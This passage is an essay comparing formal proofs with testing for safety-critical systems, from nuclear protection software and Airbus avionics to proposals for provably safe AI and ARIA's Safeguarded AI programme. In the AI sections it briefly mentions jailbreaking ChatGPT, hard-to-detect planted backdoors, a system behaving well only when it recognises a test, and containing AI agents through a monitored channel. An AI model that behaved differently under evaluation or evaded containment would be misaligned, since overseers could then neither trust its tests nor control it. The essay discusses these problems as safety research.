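The bound can be far too high because a system may keep working when an assumption is false. If it fails in only a tenth of those cases, the four assumptions contribute 0.4% instead of 4%. But the proof doesn't cover those cases, so testers have to break the assumptions on purpose and measure how often the system fails.

Tests of the whole system limit the same total without requiring a list of assumptions. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 realistic trials without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%, which is lower than any bound in the table. A proof does better only if engineers can be more certain that its assumptions hold than trials could make them that the whole system works. This is easy when a checksum can verify the assumption, but not when the assumption is about a very rare event, such as a pump sticking.

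### The probability of perfection

A 4% chance that an assumption is false can mean that it fails in 4 uses out of 100. It can also mean that there is a 4% chance of a permanent flaw in the design, which may show itself only rarely. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, treat doubt about the design separately from the frequency of failure. They call a system perfect if it would never have a critical failure however long it ran. The chance of a failure on any one use is then

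P(not perfect) × P(failure on that use, if not perfect)

Tests are good at finding flaws that cause frequent failures, but for flaws that rarely cause failures, an engineer has to rely on the proof and its assumptions. Suppose a proof leaves the engineer 96% sure that a system is perfect, and a flawed version would fail once in 100 uses. A flawed version would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so 300 successes reduce the engineer's doubt from 4% to 0.2%. If a flawed version would fail only once in a million uses, 300 successes leave the doubt at 4%. The chance of failure on the next use is then about 4 in 100 million, but the chance of at least one failure over a million uses is about 2.5%.

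Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea for systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station's main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needed to shut down. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down.

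Two channels of ordinary software can fail together because some emergencies are hard for both, as can happen with programs written by separate teams. Suppose 10% of emergencies are hard, and each channel independently fails on 1% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each then fails on 1 emergency in 1,000. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 1 emergency in a million where both fail, but the true figure is 1 in 100,000.

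A channel that may be perfect avoids this problem. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is not perfect, because a perfect B would have shut the reactor down.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
3. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about its design, so it carries no information about whether A will fail in this particular emergency. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

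The chance that the system fails is then at most the chance that A fails times the chance that B is imperfect. Tests can estimate the probability that A fails, down to about 1 in 10,000. Proof is among the strongest evidence that B is perfect, because it covers hard and easy emergencies alike.

Littlewood and Rushby do not treat a valid proof as perfection, because the specification may be wrong. They also add a probability C that something common to both channels defeats them, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs:

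P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

Their example uses 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 100 for B, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. If a far more thorough proof cut the doubt about B from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the total would fall only to 1.01 in 100,000. Almost all of the remaining risk would come from C, which no proof about B can reduce.

The method's weakness is that nobody can measure the probability that a design is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby admit that there was no experience in assessing such numbers, so they chose a cautious one. An assessor's doubts about A and B may also be linked. For example, if A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements for B. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) returned to this difficulty five years later. The formula is still useful because an assessor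 who writes down a value for C has to say how much doubt the proof does not remove.

### What aviation accepts in place of a test

Aviation has guidance on which tests of ordinary software a proof can replace. DO-178C, the guidance that regulators accept for aircraft software, appeared in 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The supplement lets developers use formal analysis instead of many reviews and tests, but they must justify that the method is sound and describe and justify every assumption, such as those about the range of the input data or the behaviour of the processor.

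If the proof is about source code, developers must also show that the property still holds after the code is translated into the machine code that the aircraft runs. They must still run some tests on the target computer, the type of hardware that will fly. These tests are meant to find faults that a proof about source code usually doesn't cover, such as a program that responds too late or mishandles a signal from another device.

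When developers run tests, they also record which parts of the code have run, and a part that never runs may do something that no requirement specifies. A proof doesn't run the code, so developers who replace tests with proofs lose this record. DO-333 therefore requires them to check other things instead, including whether the requirements specify an output for every input condition and whether the program contains code that no requirement explains.

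Before the supplement existed, Airbus had begun replacing unit tests, which try out one small function at a time, with unit proofs for parts of the A380's most critical software. Its engineers wrote logical formulas describing what each function should do, then used a tool called Caveat to help prove that the C code did it. Suppose a function has to keep a rudder command between −30 and 30 degrees. A unit test might try −31, 0 and 45, whereas a proof covers every number the function can receive. Neither shows that 30 degrees is the right limit for the aircraft. Airbus also continued to test how the functions worked together.

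This is good evidence that a proof can replace a whole category of tests, but the conditions were favourable. The functions were small, each had a precise requirement, and the engineers knew which processor would run them.

A proof that each program followed its rules would not have prevented an Airbus A340 emergency in 2005, because the mistake was in the rules for judging the health of the computers that controlled the fuel pumps. Littlewood and Rushby recount that two engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Of the two pump computers, the one judged healthier was in command, but one of its faults was that it couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both pump computers had failed.

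Littlewood and Rushby propose running a simple, formally verified monitor beside a complex program that engineers have tested. They conclude that the monitor should check properties from the safety case, such as an acceptable amount of fuel in each tank, instead of the detailed requirements of each component. Certification experts from the Americas and Europe had already suggested backup by diverse or simple designs because they were concerned that no development process could give enough confidence in a single complex program.

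Neural networks don't fit the Airbus approach well, because nobody can write a requirement for an individual weight. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, and to show that the training data cover those conditions and that the trained network is stable. The agency treats formal methods as one possible way to show stability, but its concept paper is far from an equivalent of DO-178C.

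ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to apply formal methods to the robustness of neural networks. Engineers choose a property, such as stability of the answer, and a bounded set of inputs over which to prove it. The standard doesn't set a minimum robustness radius or list tests that a certificate can replace, so two companies could both follow it and prove properties of very different value.

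### The case for proving advanced AI safe

Some researchers want proofs to do much more for AI than they do for aircraft. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of the most dangerous systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

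Their argument starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. A system that recognises tests might behave well only during them. A powerful AI system will also change the world, so its developers should expect it to meet situations that no test covered.

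Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory. The comparison is evidence for the value of theory, but bridge calculations also depend on measured strengths of steel and concrete, and on generous safety margins for what they leave out.

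The strongest part of the case is that the assumptions in a world model are explicit. If a company says only that its system passed 10,000 tests, an outsider can't easily tell which features of those tests mattered. But if the company says its proof assumes people walk no faster than 2 metres per second, anybody can object that a running child moves faster than that. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the relevant parts of the world model to be open to audit or monitoring while the system runs. Their self-driving car would have monitors that check the model's assumptions and switch to a backup when they fail. So although they argue against relying on tests alone, their proposal still requires a lot of measurement.

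Under the proposal, the verifier can sometimes check each of the AI system's outputs instead of proving something about its weights. For example, if a language model translates a program from C to Rust, a verifier can try to prove that the new program is equivalent to the old one. If the proof succeeds, people can trust the translation even if nobody understands the model that produced it.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extended the idea in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would start with simple hardware that provably meets its specification and reveals tampering, then combine such parts into larger systems with their own proofs. Possible products include chips that work only in a permitted place and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Hardware matters because attackers have broken into formally verified systems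 by exploiting physical properties of the machines they ran on.

### Whether the difficulty moves into the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model only shifts the safety problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather put that effort into threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He supports formal verification as one method among several but objects to what he considers exaggerated claims for it.

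He also considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far beyond what verification tools can handle. That is a fair objection to proofs about whole language models, but the proposal to verify outputs avoids that problem. He is less convincing when he says that a proof becomes irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. With Murray's separate allowance for rounding, ordinary classifiers lost few certificates on most datasets, so the error was real but often repairable.

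The DNA synthesiser shows how much depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds objects that nobody knows enough biology to prove that a DNA sequence is safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical laws. But it is easier to prove that a machine "cannot synthesize certain pathogens", because the machine can compare each order with a list. Ordinary software verification could prove that it rejects every sequence on the list. The proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, so someone with biological knowledge would have to keep looking for them.

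Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model. The system is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

| Chance that the model is wrong at each step | Safe for 1,000 steps | Safe for 1,000,000 steps |
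|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.0% |

These are lower limits, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but a system that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. Including the uncertainty keeps the guarantee from being overstated, but someone still has to find out how large the uncertainty is. To support an ε of 1 in 100 million by observation alone, engineers would have to compare the model with reality for about 300 million steps without finding an error, or nine and a half years at one step a second.

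Another reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might choose. The AI system's own knowledge might also be in a form that no person or verifier can read.

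Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. Tests do rely on such beliefs, for instance that the trials resemble later use. But a test of the real system can also include conditions that nobody has described, such as the crosswind missing from the taxiing plane's model. For the same reason, Weisberg wanted observation as well as models.

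Accurate world models are hardest to write for the tasks where AI is most useful. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, observes in *Formal methods + AI* that machine learning does best at tasks where people lack a good description of how things work, such as recognising scenes or anticipating what other drivers will do. Engineers who could write an accurate world model for such a task might not have needed machine learning.

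### Where the work stands

Dalrymple launched the largest public test of these ideas, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its aim was to show that AI could control physical systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

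The programme has since cancelled a phase of machine learning research planned for 2025. ARIA (2025) explains that it would probably have selected no team, because many of the abilities the phase was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme redirected the £18 million for machine learning to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and moved its applications from physical systems to cybersecurity.

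According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals had one track for teams that build and verify critical components and another for teams that attack them, so the programme funds adversarial testing alongside proofs.

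Some evidence suggests this can work. Ammann points to an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attack by testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of a system, but she expects AI to change that.

ARIA attributes the move to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, and doesn't present it as a concession to critics. But the move takes the programme to a field where world models are comparatively small. Software interacts mostly with other software and hardware, which engineers can inspect, while a model of an energy grid also has to account for weather and millions of customers.

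Ammann agrees with much of what Hatfield-Dodds says about where the difficulty moves. As AI systems take over proving, she writes, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must examine carefully. She wants tools that search for hidden assumptions and monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. She also says work remains on giving outsiders good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them. For scientific models of the climate or an epidemic, she suggests that proofs may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

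### Which is cheaper to check

Both sides therefore expect people to test assumptions. They disagree about whether checking a world model's assumptions takes less work than testing the whole system, and the answer depends on the system.

Suppose a proof about a self-driving delivery cart relies on four assumptions about the streets where the cart works. If one recorded journey can check all four, 3,000 journeys without a violation support a failure rate below 0.1%. Testing the cart directly would take the same number of journeys, so the proof saves no testing. The proof even increases the testing needed if each assumption requires its own experiment and can account for at most a quarter of the 0.1%. The company then needs about 12,000 trials for each assumption, or 48,000 in total.

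The proof starts to save journeys when the company changes the software. Direct testing requires 3,000 new trials for every version. With the proof-based method, the company can reuse its recordings of the streets, and a computer can check the new proof. After ten versions, the company has saved 27,000 journeys. It can also record the streets from an ordinary van, before a dangerous version of the cart has driven anywhere.

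This works only if the new software doesn't change how the surroundings behave. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which old recordings would not show. An AI system that persuades people or reorganises a business changes its surroundings far more than a cart does, so its developers would have to collect new evidence much more often.

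Engineers can also make an assumption easier to check by making it weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier then has to prove that the system is safe in every case. Suppose a household robot takes half a second to stop. If the model assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, the robot has to stop when someone comes within about 1 metre, not counting its own movement. But a running child would break the assumption. If the model allows for 8 metres per second, hardly anyone at home will ever break it, but the robot has to stop whenever a person is within 4 metres, so it would rarely move in a small flat.

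Assumptions of this kind may be acceptable when the goal is to contain an AI agent. The specification can require that the agent's program send data only through one monitored channel, and the proof can cover anything the software interface permits the agent to attempt, so nobody has to predict the agent's intentions. The remaining assumptions concern the hardware, the unverified code and the routes by which data could leave the machine, and testers can attack each of these directly.

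It is much harder to see how checking the assumptions could be practical for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust version of this specification would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. Developers would have to check those facts for every kind of user, which would take far more work than testing the chatbot's answers. Such tests could estimate how often the chatbot gives harmful advice to people like those in the sample, but could not guarantee that it never would.
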